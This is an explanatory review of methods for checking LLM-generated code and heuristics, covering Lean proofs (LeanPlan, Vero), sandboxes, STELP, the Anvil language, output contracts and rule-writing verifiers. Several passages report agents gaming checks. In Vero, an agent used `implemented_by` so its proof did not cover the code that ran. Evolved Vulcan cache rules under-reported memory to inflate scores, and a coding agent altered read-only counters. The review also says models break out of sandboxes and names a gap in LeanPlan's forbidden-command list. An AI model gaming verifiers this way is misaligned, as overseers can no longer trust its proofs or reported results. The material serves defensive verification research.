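*W* is the set of waiting passengers, who each need two actions, one to board and one to leave. *R* is the set of passengers in the lift, who only have to leave. *F* is the set of floors the lift still has to visit, which includes every floor where a passenger is waiting and the destination of everyone not yet delivered, but not the lift's current floor. The vertical bars give the size of each set, and every action counts as 1.

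Suppose the lift is on floor 1. Ann is on floor 2 and wants to go to floor 3, while Bob is on floor 3 and wants to go to floor 2. The best plan takes seven actions.

| Last action | Waiting | Riding | Floors in *F* | Estimate | True remaining cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 2 | 0 | 2, 3 | 6 | 7 |
| Move to 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Ann boards | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Move to 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
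| Ann leaves | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Bob boards | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Move to 2 | 0 | 1 | none | 1 | 1 |
| Bob leaves | 0 | 0 | none | 0 | 0 |

The estimate starts one too low because the lift has to visit floor 2 twice and the heuristic counts only one visit. The estimate never drops by more than 1 in a single action.

The general proof covers the same three actions. A move reaches one floor, so it can remove at most one floor from *F*. Boarding turns a waiting passenger into a riding one, which lowers 2|*W*| + |*R*| by 1 and leaves *F* unchanged. Leaving lowers |*R*| by 1 and also leaves *F* unchanged, because it happens on the current floor, which *F* already excludes. At the goal, all three sets are empty.

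A small change to the heuristic would break this proof. If it counted floors separately for each passenger, Ann and Bob would contribute two each and the first estimate would be 8, which is more than the true cost of 7. The first move would then lower the estimate by 2, since Ann is waiting on floor 2 and Bob wants to go there. LeanPlan gives the LLM a command that searches reachable states for violations like this one and reports which action causes them, so the LLM can avoid working on an impossible proof.

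The finished proof covers lifts with any number of floors and passengers, and the theorem is about the same function that the planner compiles and runs. Lean also helps with the two conditions that Python does not enforce. It accepts a function in a proof only if the function terminates on every input, and an ordinary Lean function from states to numbers cannot change the search's list.

Some of the other heuristics combine proofs with checks. In Sokoban, where a robot pushes boxes through a maze, the heuristic uses tables of shortest distances. LeanPlan checks each finished table for the properties that the admissibility proof needs, so Pereira and colleagues did not require a proof that the code computing the tables is correct. If a table fails, LeanPlan uses a table of zeros instead, which makes the estimates less useful but keeps them from being too high.

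### What LeanPlan accepts

An LLM agent writes the heuristic and the proof together, runs Lean and the planner itself, and revises its work until it sees no further improvement. A separate control program then examines the files:

1. It searches them for new axioms and for three Lean commands, `sorry`, `admit` and `native_decide`, which skip a proof or rely on unverified code.
2. It rebuilds the proofs and the planner, and checks that the theorems depend only on Lean's standard axioms.
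3. It confirms that the heuristic's assumptions hold for every training task.
4. It runs the planner on those tasks and compares the results with those of Scorpion, a leading optimal planner that does not use LLMs.

LeanPlan must solve at least as many training tasks as Scorpion and examine fewer states in total on the tasks both solve. Without this last test, the agent could submit a heuristic that always returns zero, which is easy to prove admissible.

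The assumptions in step 3 are necessary because a task file can follow the rules of the planning language and still describe something absurd. For example, a file could put the lift on floor 1 and a passenger on floor 2, and give that passenger two destinations, floors 3 and 4. The passenger can get out at either one, so four actions are enough, but *F* contains three floors, so the estimate is 5. The Miconic proof therefore assumes that each passenger has one destination. LeanPlan checks this and the proof's other assumptions before each search, and does not use the heuristic on a task that fails the check.

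The agent chooses the assumptions, so it can use them to avoid difficult cases. The training tasks limit this only as far as they are varied. In Cisterns, a new domain about moving water between tanks, the assumptions excluded three of the 90 test tasks, one of which Scorpion solved. These were the only refusals among 1,170 test tasks. LeanPlan counts a refusal as an unsolved task, so the gap in the proof is at least visible. The checks also exposed a mistake in the competition's training data, where one task marked a tile as clear while a robot occupied it.

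### Results and remaining trust

LeanPlan solved 281 of 900 test tasks in ten domains from the 2023 competition, and Scorpion solved 221. In three new domains, which the LLM could not have seen in public training data, LeanPlan solved 67 of 270 tasks and Scorpion solved 51. Much of LeanPlan's lead in the competition domains comes from Spanner, where the generated heuristic detects early that a worker has left too few tools within reach. Without Spanner, LeanPlan solved 209 tasks and Scorpion solved 191, and Scorpion did better in four domains.

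Lean removes the proofs before running the program, so they do not slow it down. To measure how much writing the search in a form that supports Lean proofs slows it down, Pereira and colleagues ran LeanPlan and Scorpion without a useful heuristic. LeanPlan's search took about 1.5 times as long as Scorpion's on the competition tasks that both solved.

The agent, which used GPT-5.6 Sol, took an average of 70 minutes and $17.30 per domain to develop a heuristic and its proof. It succeeded in all thirteen domains, although the researchers ran it only once in each. At that price, a company that solves many tasks from the same domain can afford a proof, provided the domain fits LeanPlan's restrictions. LeanPlan currently requires every action to have the same cost, which would exclude most delivery problems.

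The proofs do not show that a task is impossible, because LeanPlan represents infinity by 2^40 and discards any state with an estimate that high. The theorem rules out only plans that cost less than 2^40. When the list of states is empty, LeanPlan reports only that it found no plan.

The proofs also do not cover the trusted base, which includes Lean's compiler and the code that reads task files. A mistake in the file reader could give LeanPlan the wrong goal, and it would then return a provably optimal plan for the wrong task. Ordinary testing gives some protection against such mistakes. VAL accepted every plan in the experiments, and whenever several planners solved the same task, their plans had the same cost. Scorpion does not use LeanPlan's file reader or its definitions of the planning language, so a serious mistake in either would probably have made their results differ.

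An LLM can also help produce admissible heuristics without writing a proof. Pereira and colleagues describe a method by Windy Phung and colleagues (2026) in which an LLM writes a program that chooses simplified versions of the task. In the lift example, a simplified task might ignore everyone except Ann. Fixed code finds the exact cost of each simplified task and combines the results. Leaving out part of a task never raises its cost, and the combination step divides each action's cost among the simplified tasks so that nothing is counted twice. The total is therefore never too high, whichever simplifications the LLM picks. This is another fixed framework, so one proof about the framework replaces a separate proof for each heuristic. However, the heuristic must have this form, whereas LeanPlan accepts any Lean function that the agent can prove admissible.

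### Verifying whole programs

When no fixed search surrounds the generated code, the proof has to cover everything the program does. Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested in *Vero* whether agents could write such proofs for entire software projects. They translated parts of 43 existing projects into Lean, including a shortest-path library and a smart contract, and fixed the data types, each function's inputs and outputs, and 2,705 specifications. In the main test, the agent has to write all the functions and prove that they meet the specifications.

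In a small banking example, one specification requires that, for every ledger and every account number not yet in it, creating the account gives it a balance of zero. A proof of this covers ledgers of any size. But a function that also emptied all the other accounts would satisfy this specification, so each project needs many specifications.

The best agent, using GPT-5.5, completed 27 of the 43 projects within 90 minutes each and proved 87 percent of the individual specifications. A project counts as complete only if the agent proves all its specifications, because the code may still have a bug if any are unproved. Newer models would probably do better.

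A proof that a program is correct can leave out whether it is efficient. One project solves the assignment problem, in which a company gives each worker one job at the lowest total cost. The reference program uses the Hungarian method, an efficient algorithm that is difficult to reason about. When the agents had to verify this program, none of them proved more than 12 of its 19 specifications. When they could write their own, three of the four wrote programs that try every possible assignment and keep the cheapest, and they proved all 19.

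Their programs are correct, but with 20 workers there are about 2.4 × 10^18 assignments to try, so the programs would not finish in any reasonable time. The specifications require the cheapest assignment but do not limit running time. In two other cases that Ye and colleagues found, an agent used a sorting function from Lean's library instead of hand-written code, which also made verification easier and is usually good practice. LeanPlan's controller discourages harmful substitutions by running the planner against a competitor under a time limit.

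An agent can also make a proof worthless without changing the specification. Lean lets programmers define what "less than or equal to" means for a type of data. If an agent defines it as always true, every list of such data counts as sorted. Vero's graders therefore copy only the sections the agent was allowed to edit into a fresh version of the project, then search those sections for such definitions.

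The most serious trick found was in the shortest-path project. The agent defined its function as whatever number the specification required, which made the proof trivial. It then used Lean's `implemented_by` attribute to run an ordinary shortest-path algorithm instead, so the proof did not cover the code that ran. Testing did not reveal the switch because the algorithm gave the same results as the reference on 20,440 generated graphs. Vero's grader now rejects the attribute wherever an agent writes program code.

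LeanPlan's published list of forbidden commands does not include `implemented_by`, and its check for extra axioms would not detect the attribute, because the attribute adds no axioms. In principle, an agent could prove that a weak heuristic is admissible while the planner ran a stronger one that is not. Nothing suggests that this happened, and the equal plan costs in the experiments are evidence against it. Still, adding the attribute to the list would be a sensible precaution.

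### From a request to a specification

So far, researchers have supplied the specification, but most people who ask an LLM for a program have only a request in ordinary language. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu and colleagues, 2025) proposes an intermediate step, a *formal query* that resembles English but has an exact meaning. The paper's system, Astrogator, works with Ansible, a language that administrators use to configure computers remotely. One example of a query is `install zsh; set default shell for user="dev" to zsh`. The user confirms that the query matches what they want, an LLM writes the program, and a verifier works out what changes the program makes and compares them with the query.

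The researchers tested the Astrogator verifier on 1,260 programs that six LLMs wrote for 21 tasks. Judging by tests on virtual machines, 334 of the programs were correct. Astrogator accepted 277 of these and 70 of the 926 incorrect programs, so about one in five of the programs it accepted were wrong.

Most of those 70 programs satisfy the query under some assumption that was false on the test machines. One task was to copy a file from one folder to another on the remote computer. In 49 cases, Astrogator accepted a program that failed this task because it copied a file with the same name from the administrator's own computer, which works only if the two files have the same contents. Astrogator lists such assumptions so that the user can reject them, but in the experiment the researchers accepted every program that satisfied the query, whatever it assumed.

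Another seven programs took an action when they shouldn't have. One task is to create a file if it does not already exist, and four of the accepted programs overwrote the file even when it did. The query covers only the case where the file is missing, though a person would assume that an existing file should stay as it is. Astrogator permits actions beyond those in the query because many are harmless or necessary, such as creating a missing folder.

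Councilman and colleagues describe the difficulty in terms of two sets, the programs the user would be happy with and the programs that satisfy the specification. If the specification leaves out some of the user's wishes, the second set is larger. A proof can show only that a program is in the second set, because only the user knows what belongs in the first.

The query also leaves out details that the user can't be expected to know. A user can ask for the Python library "numpy" without knowing that its package is called `python3-numpy` on some systems. Astrogator looks up the name in a table that the researchers wrote by hand, so the table is part of the trusted base. Mistakes in it can make Astrogator accept incorrect programs or reject correct ones. Some of the 57 correct programs that Astrogator rejected used a valid setting, such as `LC_ALL="C"`, but the table listed only the version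 without quotation marks.

The researchers wrote the queries in the experiment themselves. They expect LLMs could draft them, but warn that an incorrect draft would lead to a guarantee about the wrong task. The experiment did not test whether users would notice the error.

### Reviewing a specification

The main reply to this problem is that people can review a short specification more reliably than a long program. LeanPlan's two properties, for example, fit on two lines and are the same in all thirteen domains, so experts can examine them once. Nobody has to read the heuristics or the proofs to know that the plans are optimal, although someone should read the assumptions for each domain. In Vero, one agent wrote more than 6,000 lines of proof for a single smart contract, but a reviewer doesn't have to read them because Lean checks them.

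The reply is less convincing when the specification is long. Vero averages 63 specifications per project, with a maximum of 203. Ye and colleagues reviewed them by hand and also let agents submit proofs that a specification was impossible to satisfy, contradicted another or did not hold for the reference program. This exposed 38 faulty specifications in nine projects, which they corrected before the final evaluation. One pair, which manual review had missed, set opposite requirements for the equals sign in Base64, a common text encoding.

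Such an audit finds specifications that conflict with each other or with a working program. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot catch a specification that is consistent and satisfiable but describes the wrong behavior, and they still depend on human review for that.

A weakness of short specifications is that readers notice a wrong statement more easily than a missing one. The query about creating a file is a single line, written by people who knew the subject well. Reading the generated program would not necessarily be easier, because a reviewer would have to work out what it does before asking whether anyone wants that. Correcting a specification also has a longer-lasting effect than correcting a program, because the correction applies to every program the LLM writes afterwards.

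One way to look for omissions in a specification is to write a few deliberately bad programs and check whether it excludes them. If the delivery company's specification required only that no van be overloaded, a program that sent out no vans would pass.

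## Sandboxes, restricted languages and output contracts

A machine-checked proof usually covers one program, so code that a model rewrites hundreds of times would need hundreds of proofs. Limiting what any generated program can do often takes less work, but it doesn't establish that a particular program is correct. A sandbox limits what the program can reach while it runs, and a restricted language limits what the model can write. An output contract sets a condition that every output must meet before the framework uses it.

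### Sandboxes

Inside a sandbox, *process isolation* keeps the program's memory separate from other programs' memory. *Resource limits* cap the program's processor time and memory, so an endless loop ends when the time runs out. *Permission lists* name the files, servers or functions the program may use, and the sandbox blocks everything else.

*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) lists Docker and Firecracker among the common sandboxing tools, along with the mechanisms behind them. On Linux, *namespaces* give a program its own view of the machine, so it cannot open files or reach networks outside that view. *Seccomp filters* restrict the requests the program can make to the kernel, the core of the operating system. A *hypervisor* runs the program in its own virtual computer.

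None of these mechanisms checks whether the answer is correct, so an ordering rule running in a sealed container can leave out customer D and still return its list.

What the company puts inside the container also matters, because a container around the whole solver protects only what is outside it. The generated code can still accidentally overwrite the stored routes and loads unless it runs in a separate process, which is slower.

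AI models sometimes break out of their sandboxes, and AI companies now test for this. In *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, Pogorelec (2026) reports less of this behavior in Anthropic's latest model.

### STELP, a guard inside the language

In *STELP*, Shinde, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026) apply resource limits and permission lists in the programming language itself. They worked at the bank Capital One when they built the system, and wanted to run LLM-generated Python code immediately, without human review. They argue that starting a container for every request adds delay and that giving a container safe network access is complicated. They still recommend combining several layers of protection.

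STELP handles a program as follows.

1. It parses the program into a *syntax tree*, a structured list of its statements and expressions.
2. It compares the tree with a list of permitted constructs and refuses a program that uses anything else.
3. It executes the program one statement at a time, checking each function call against another list and enforcing limits on loops and time.
4. It sends calls to outside tools, such as a database, through a separate service that has its own time limits and retries failed calls.
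5. If it stops the program, a second LLM explains the reason to the one that wrote the code, which can then try again.

The configuration in the main safety test permits ordinary loops, functions and arithmetic, about 25 of Python's built-in functions and eight standard libraries. It leaves out `open`, so a program cannot read files, and has no networking library. It rejects any loop that begins `while True`. Other loops can run at most 100,000 times and nest at most five deep, and the whole program has 200 milliseconds to run.

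Because STELP checks calls as it reaches them, it can stop a program partway through. In one example, a program calls a Wikipedia search tool and a database tool, then tries to open a network connection. STELP blocks the last line, but the program has already written to the database. A company that wanted either all of a program's tool calls to take effect or none of them would have to hold back the calls until the program finished, or be able to undo them.

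For the test, Shinde and colleagues took 164 harmless programs from HumanEval, a standard set of coding problems, and had an LLM insert faults such as endless loops and attempts to read private files. People then removed the unsuitable results, leaving 470 unsafe programs. STELP stopped all of them and ran 98.1 percent of the harmless ones. CodeShield, a scanner from Meta that looks for known bad patterns without running the code, blocked 68 percent of the unsafe programs and allowed 93 percent of the harmless ones.

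The comparison favors STELP, because the researchers built its permission list from the smallest set of permissions that the harmless programs in the same test needed. A list made for one collection of programs will refuse more of another. In 311 of the 470 cases, the program called a function that was not on the list, and in 22 it imported a library that was not. Another 70 contained a `while True` loop, and only 19 ran into the time limit. So a short list of what is allowed caught most of the cases, and nobody had to predict the particular attack. The time limit is still necessary, because a loop that begins `while 1 < 2` gets past the ban on `while True`.

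Shinde and colleagues also tested what they call correctness by running 361 programs in both STELP and ordinary Python. The outputs matched every time, so STELP runs faulty logic just as Python does. A rule that returned `[c for c in customers if c != 4]` would leave customer 4 out of every plan, even though its only operations, a loop over a list and a comparison, look harmless.

The delay is small for STELP's intended use. Half of the programs in a timing test took no more than 0.19 milliseconds longer than in ordinary Python, although the longest delay was 520 milliseconds. The delay matters more in a routing search as fast as VRPAgent's, where an entire round may take less time than the roughly 49 microseconds STELP adds to a single variable assignment.

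### Anvil, a language without the dangerous parts

STELP's list of permitted constructs is a restricted language, but it allows `while` loops and functions that call themselves, so it needs clocks and counters to stop them. The Anvil language in *Vulcan* leaves such constructs out. Vulcan generates heuristics for computer systems, such as the rule that picks which item to delete from a full cache (a store of recently used data). These rules run inside fast C and C++ programs, where checking every statement would be too slow.

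Anvil looks like C++ but has only single values, arithmetic, if-statements, loops with a fixed bound and mathematical functions. It has no pointers (variables that hold memory addresses) and no heap allocation (getting more memory while the program runs). Each omission gives every Anvil program a property.

| Anvil leaves out | So the program cannot | Property |
|---|---|---|
| Pointers and arrays | read or write outside its own data, or use memory after releasing it | memory safety |
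| Heap allocation and data that lasts from one call to the next | keep claiming memory without giving it back | freedom from leaks |
| Recursion (functions that call themselves) and unbounded loops | run forever | termination |

The Anvil compiler rejects a program that uses anything outside the language and translates the rest into C. This takes less than a second per function and adds no run-time overhead. The properties also hold in cases that no test reaches. When the researchers let a coding agent edit a cache program freely, one of its heuristics freed the same memory twice, and their tests never triggered the bug.

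A useful rule often needs a history, such as how many times programs have used an item recently, but Anvil code cannot store one. Instead, a fixed library has components called *listeners* that keep running averages, percentiles and recent values. The rule gets these by calling external functions that accept and return single numbers. An Anvil program is therefore guaranteed to have the three properties as long as every external function linked to it has them too.

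One of these functions, `get_kth`, returns a chosen entry from a window of recent values. If the window holds 18 values, the generated code calls it for the thousandth, and the function does not check the number, the program reads outside the window even though the generated code contains no array. The bounds check has therefore moved from the generated code to the library, where people can review it once and use it for many heuristics. The trusted base includes the listeners (about 1,000 lines of C++), the Anvil compiler (about 3,500 lines) and the C compiler behind it.

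Anvil code still needs limits on time and memory, even though it is guaranteed to terminate and not to leak memory. Three nested loops with a bound of 100,000 each make 10^15 passes, which take more than eleven days at a billion passes per second. The model also sets the size of the window the code keeps, and a window of a billion values may not fit in memory even though it never grows.

The properties also don't restrict what number the rule returns. A simplified excerpt from one generated caching rule divides an item's number of uses by the time between its arrival and its latest use. For an item not used since it arrived, that time is zero, and the result can be infinity or the special value "not a number". The full rule may guard against this, but the fixed code that ranks the scores should still check for "not a number", because it is neither larger nor smaller than any other value and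 can make a sort go wrong.

Anvil has no lists, so an ordering rule for a routing solver would have to return scores for the framework to sort, and it could not drop a customer. For the removal rule, which builds a group of neighbors, the framework could pick one customer at a time and have the rule rescore the others after each pick, using their distance to the group so far. That would take many more calls, and the rule could not select the group as a whole.

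Vulcan reports the same difficulty in a scheduling problem. One function decided whether to move a job to another region and a separate one chose the region, so the first could not take into account how attractive the destinations were.

### SEVerA: sample, check, fall back

An output contract lets the model produce anything, then tests the result. It consists of a *precondition*, which the input must satisfy, and a *postcondition*, which the output must satisfy whenever the input meets the precondition. The permutation test for VRPAgent's ordering rule is a simple example.

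Banerjee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SEVerA*, attach a contract of this kind to every call that a program makes to an LLM. Each call works like this:

1. The program asks the model for an output.
2. A checker tests the output against the postcondition, and the program uses the output if it passes.
3. If it fails, the program tells the model which parts of the contract it broke and asks again, up to a fixed number of times. The experiments allowed five.
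4. If every attempt fails, the program runs a *fallback*, ordinary code that does not call a model. A verifier has already proved that the fallback's output always meets the contract.

The whole procedure meets the contract because every output either passed the check or came from the fallback, and in both cases it meets the contract. This proof does not depend on the model, so it still holds after someone retrains or replaces the model.

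In one example, a small neural network must choose a number between two limits. If it keeps choosing numbers outside them, the fallback moves the last one to the nearest limit. In another, an LLM adds annotations to a program to help a verifier, without changing the program itself. The fallback returns the original program, which always meets the contract but is rarely useful. By itself, this fallback solved 5.1 percent of the tasks in HumanEvalDafny, a set of such programs.

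How often the fallback runs therefore matters. If each draw passes with probability *p*, independently of the others, all *k* draws fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* = 0.3 and *k* = 5, this is 0.7^5, or about 17 percent. Reducing it to below 1 percent would take 13 draws.

The formula underestimates how often the fallback runs when some inputs are harder than others. Suppose *p* is 0.6 for half of the inputs and zero for the rest. The average is still 0.3, but the fallback runs on just over half of the inputs, because extra draws don't help when *p* is zero.

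Something similar probably happened on HumanEvalDafny. Without SEVerA, Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke the rules on 8.1 percent of the tasks. If five draws failed independently at that rate, the fallback would run between three and four times in a million. The fallback ran on 9.1 percent of the tasks in a version of SEVerA that redrew without telling the model what was wrong. The two percentages are not strictly comparable, since the prompts differ and SEVerA's contracts may be stricter, but the simplest explanation is that the model fails on the same few tasks every time. Telling the model which conditions it had broken reduced the fallback rate to 5.1 percent. Across the benchmarks where Banerjee and colleagues measured it, the rate ranged from 2.1 percent on math word problems to 21.6 percent on airline customer service.

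The airline test also shows that an LLM can obey every rule and still fail at the task. The LLM has to change bookings and issue refunds in simulated conversations while following the company's policies. A small open model, Qwen3-8B, broke a policy in 68.4 percent of the conversations and met the customer's request in 13.2 percent. With SEVerA, the same model broke no policies and met the request in 52.6 percent.

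In SEVerA, an LLM writes the fallbacks, the contracts for individual calls and the program that makes the calls. But the user supplies the overall specification, and the verifier must prove that the program meets it. If the LLM writes a contract that is too weak, the proof fails and the program is never run on real inputs. This happened in part of one experiment, on finding formulas that fit data within known bounds. SEVerA found a verified program for 33 of the 35 problems and returned nothing for the other two.

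The guarantee depends on the checkers the user supplies. Banerjee and colleagues assume that these are correct, always finish and have no side effects. They mention earlier checkers that compared programs as text and missed cases where a model had altered the program it was supposed to annotate. They also assume that translating the verified program into Python preserves its meaning. The contracts do not limit the number of model calls or the time they take.

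### Rules that the model writes

Sometimes nobody has written the rules down in a form that a program can check. In *AutoHarness*, Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) had an LLM work out the rules itself. They started from a chess competition in which illegal moves accounted for 78 percent of the losses by Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's smaller models.

The same model wrote a Python function that accepts or rejects a proposed move. It started with a rough version and played many games with it. When illegal moves produced errors, the model received up to five of them and revised the code. This continued until every move was legal or time ran out, and took 14.5 revisions on average and 64 for standard chess. During play, the model proposes a move, the function checks it, and a rejected move goes back to the model with a warning.

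Lou and colleagues tested the finished functions on 145 text games, with ten runs of 1,000 moves per game, and every move was legal. This is good evidence but not proof. Even if the moves were independent, 10,000 legal moves would be compatible with an error rate of about 0.03 percent. They are not independent, and ten runs might miss a mistake about a rare situation, such as an unusual kind of capture in chess.

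The training also can't detect a filter that blocks legal moves, because only illegal moves lead to a revision. A chess filter that wrongly banned castling would still score 100 percent. Results from later matches suggest that the filters were not badly over-strict. Gemini 2.5 Flash, using the filters, won 56.3 percent of its two-player games against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro and lost 38.2 percent.

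This approach needs something that reliably reports violations, as a game does. A delivery company already knows that every customer must get a delivery and that a van holds 10 units. A person can write a checker for these rules in a few lines, so there is little reason to have a model infer them.

In *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025), a user states a rule in ordinary language, such as that an agent must never email people outside the company. An LLM then writes both a *policy*, a Python function that allows or denies an action, and the constraints that the policy must satisfy. It can ask the user about anything ambiguous, or pick the most plausible reading if nobody is there to answer. After automatic tests, a verifier called Nagini tries to prove that the policy satisfies the constraints, and the LLM keeps revising until the proof succeeds or it runs out of attempts.

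Such a proof shows that two pieces of the model's work agree. If the LLM misunderstood the request, both can contain the same misunderstanding, and the proof will still succeed. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the user has to check the constraints by hand. SEVerA avoids this problem because the user supplies its overall specification.

A further gap arises at run time because the policy needs structured inputs, such as a list of addresses, and another LLM extracts these from the agent's text. In an example from the system's instructions, the text is a request for the agent to email alex@example.com and a person named Dona, whose address is not given. The sample answer lists "dona@example.com" as the second recipient. If her real address were outside the company, even a perfectly verified policy would approve the email, because it would check the invented address.

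The experiments do not show how much the proof contributes. On a benchmark of attacks against agents, slightly more than half succeeded when the agent had no defense. The LLM's first policy reduced this to about 10 percent, and validation and testing reduced it to zero before the verifier ran. A simpler defense, which asked an LLM whether each action was allowed, also stopped every attack, but it let the agent finish only 40 percent of its legitimate tasks, compared with 63 percent for VeriGuard. On a different benchmark, about users' access to website functions, policies from GPT-4o missed 1 percent of the forbidden actions, and about 9 percent of their refusals were mistakes.

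Miculicich and colleagues also compared ways of responding to a violation. Ending the task stopped every attack, but the agent completed none of its tasks. Blocking only the offending tool call let it complete 45 percent. Explaining the violation and asking for a new plan raised this to 62 percent, but 12 percent of the attacks succeeded. Combining the last two responses gave the best results. The same choice arises in a routing framework when a rule returns a bad list. The framework can abandon the search, skip the round or substitute a list known to be valid.

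### Proving the boundary instead of the model's code

The contracts in SEVerA and VeriGuard apply to particular programs and policies. Moon and Varshney prove a theorem about the framework itself, the fixed software that carries out an agent's actions. They assume only that the AI returns an action from a fixed list, and it may return any action on the list at any time.

The safety policy is a condition on each step, written Π(*s*, *a*, *e*, *s*′). Here *s* is the state of the framework before the step, *a* is the action the AI chose, *e* is the effect on the outside world and *s*′ is the state afterwards. A policy might allow the framework to read files only from a certain folder. If the AI requests a file outside that folder, the framework can take a step that has no outside effect.

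The theorem has two premises:

- In a simplified model of the framework, every step satisfies the policy, whatever sequence of actions the AI chooses.
- The real framework *refines* the model. They start in matching states, and every step of the real framework has a matching step in the model with the same action. If the step in the model satisfies its policy, the real step satisfies the corresponding policy too.

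Every step of the real framework therefore satisfies the policy. The proof is by induction, like the one for delivery routes. The two systems match at the start, and each step keeps them matched. A verifier checks both premises.

Moon and Varshney need one more assumption to apply the theorem to a running system. This assumption, *effect exclusivity*, is that every outside effect available to the AI must pass through the framework's list of actions. Generated C++ code can easily break it, since an ordering rule can open a network connection itself and still return a normal list. Moon and Varshney therefore also recommend a sandbox to limit the damage from anything that bypasses the framework. The list of actions also has to be narrow, because if it includes "run any command", the framework can guarantee very little about what happens next.

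### Five faulty operators

The table below shows the safeguards applied one at a time to five faulty versions of VRPAgent's ordering rule. The outer framework is the search as Berto and colleagues describe it, with no added checks. The sandbox runs the rule in a separate process with a time limit and no network access. The restricted language is Anvil, with safe external functions. The output contract applies the permutation test and falls back to the original order if the test fails. The full proof shows that a rule written in Lean always finishes and returns each customer exactly once.

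The poor ordering is the sequence D, C from the four-customer example, which cost 28 instead of 24. It breaks no rule, so none of the safeguards rejects it, and only the evaluator can filter it out.

A sandbox and an output contract together deal with the other four faults, and the model can keep writing ordinary C++. However, passing data between processes adds time to every round. Anvil avoids this delay but allows only rules that return a number.

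| Faulty rule | Outer framework | Sandbox | Restricted language | Output contract | Full proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endless loop | Not stopped: the search waits forever | Stopped at the time limit | Stopped: the language has no endless loops | Not stopped: there is no output to check | Stopped |
| Out-of-bounds write | Not stopped: it can change the stored loads | Contained: it can damage only the rule's own process | Stopped: there are no pointers or arrays | Not stopped: the list can be correct while other data is damaged | Stopped: ordinary Lean code checks or proves its bounds |
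| Dropped customer | Not stopped: the routes leave someone out | Not stopped | Stopped: the rule returns scores, and the framework keeps the list | Stopped: the original order replaces the faulty list | Stopped |
| Network call | Not stopped | Stopped | Stopped, unless an external function makes the call | Not stopped: the list can still be correct | Stopped: an ordinary Lean function cannot make one |
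| Valid but poor ordering | Not stopped, but the routes stay valid | Not stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped: the proof does not cover cost |

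## Controlled experiments: what constraint costs and gains

Some of these safeguards may make good rules harder to write. But a model that can edit the entire program can also damage more of it. To measure either effect, an experiment has to vary only how much the model may write, but most of the experiments below change several things at once.

### Three amounts of freedom

*Vulcan*, a paper from the University of Texas at Austin, compares three amounts of freedom for an LLM writing the rule that decides which item a full cache deletes. It tests the rules in a cache simulator on ten recorded sequences of disk requests and measures their improvement over first in, first out (FIFO), which deletes the item that has been in the cache longest. The ranges below run from the sequence where the best rule helped least to the one where it helped most.

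| What the LLM could write | Improvement over FIFO | Faults |
|---|---|---|
| A function that picks one of eight items preselected by a standard rule | 0.05% to 7.76% | No memory errors, crashes or endless loops |
| The whole rule, in an evolutionary loop that produced 50 versions | 1.2% to 13.66%, after manual repair | Several rules, including the best, under-reported their memory use |
| Anything in the simulator's code, using a coding agent in ten separate attempts | 0.2% to 23% | Four of the ten rules changed read-only counters, and one could free the same memory twice |

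The under-reporting inflated the scores in the evolutionary loop. A rule may store notes about each item, such as how often programs have used it, but it must report their size to the simulator. Some rules reported 16 bytes per item and used up to 40. In a 1,000,000-byte cache with 100-byte items, the simulator would admit 8,620 items if the notes were reported as 16 bytes each, but only 7,142 if they were reported as 40. Under-reporting therefore lets the cache hold about 21 percent more items, which reduces misses even if the rule chooses items badly. With 4,000-byte items, the advantage would be only 0.6 percent.

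This is the same weakness as in a routing evaluator that rewards dropped customers. The evaluator relied on a number that the generated code supplied, and evolution kept the rules that got that number wrong. The researchers had to correct the rules by hand before they could compare them with anything.

The coding agent did not use this loophole, but it broke other rules of the simulator. The double-free bug was in the code for deleting a particular item on request. The tests deleted items only to make room for new ones, so they never ran that code.

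An appendix to the paper gives different figures for the two unconstrained experiments. There, the evolutionary loop improves on FIFO by 3 to 5.1 percent and the agent by 36.4 to 46.8 percent, and all fifty of the loop's rules under-report their memory. In both accounts, the agent achieved higher gains than the loop and both methods produced rules unfit for use, but the size of the gains is much less certain.

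The very narrow interface prevented these faults, but it also prevented nearly all the improvement. The best result came from preselecting the eight least recently used items. Deleting the least recently used item without an LLM already improves on FIFO by 0.04 to 7.53 percent, so the generated function added almost nothing. When FIFO did the preselecting, the gain was at most 0.19 percent, probably because the function could choose only from the eight oldest items. It could keep a popular item for longer, but it couldn't delete a useless new one.

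The comparison between the narrow function and the evolutionary loop is the fairest, since the researchers ran both for 50 rounds on the same request sequences. The agent had a different budget, about $3.20 and 11 to 28 minutes per rule according to the appendix, so its higher scores may be partly due to the extra work on each rule.

### A middle position

Vulcan's own design gives the model more freedom than writing only the narrow function, but less than writing the whole program. The model writes the decision rule in Anvil and can use the fixed library of statistics. The researchers did not report results for this design on the ten request sequences, but they compared it directly with unconstrained search on a different problem, renting computers.

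Cloud companies rent out spare machines, called *spot instances*, for as little as one-eleventh of the normal price, but can take them back at any moment. A scheduler has to finish a job by a deadline as cheaply as possible. At regular intervals, it chooses whether to use a spot instance, use a full-price machine or wait. A greedy scheduler uses spot instances whenever it can and switches to full-price machines only when waiting longer would risk missing the deadline. The researchers measured savings relative to this greedy scheduler over 21,600 simulated jobs.

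The researchers gave Vulcan and an unconstrained search the same models (a mix of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5), the same evolutionary software and 100 rounds each. Vulcan's scheduler saved $7.12 per job, $2.81 more than the best scheduler from the unconstrained search. The other two amounts in this table follow from the ratios the researchers published.

| Scheduler | Average saving per job over the greedy scheduler |
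|---|---|
| Best hand-made scheduler | about $1.45 |
| Vulcan without the library of statistics | about $2.74 |
| Unconstrained search | $4.31 |
| Vulcan | $7.12 |

Vulcan therefore saved about 4.9 times as much as the hand-made scheduler and 1.7 times as much as unconstrained search. These ratios compare savings, not the total cost of the jobs.

The hand-made scheduler pays full price for a machine whenever it falls behind a steady pace, even if spot instances have been plentiful. It cost more than the greedy scheduler on 52 percent of the jobs. Vulcan's rule treats spot instances as scarce if they have been available less than 35 percent of the time, or less than half the time with no long unbroken stretch of availability in the last 18 readings. When they are scarce, it pays for a reliable machine sooner.

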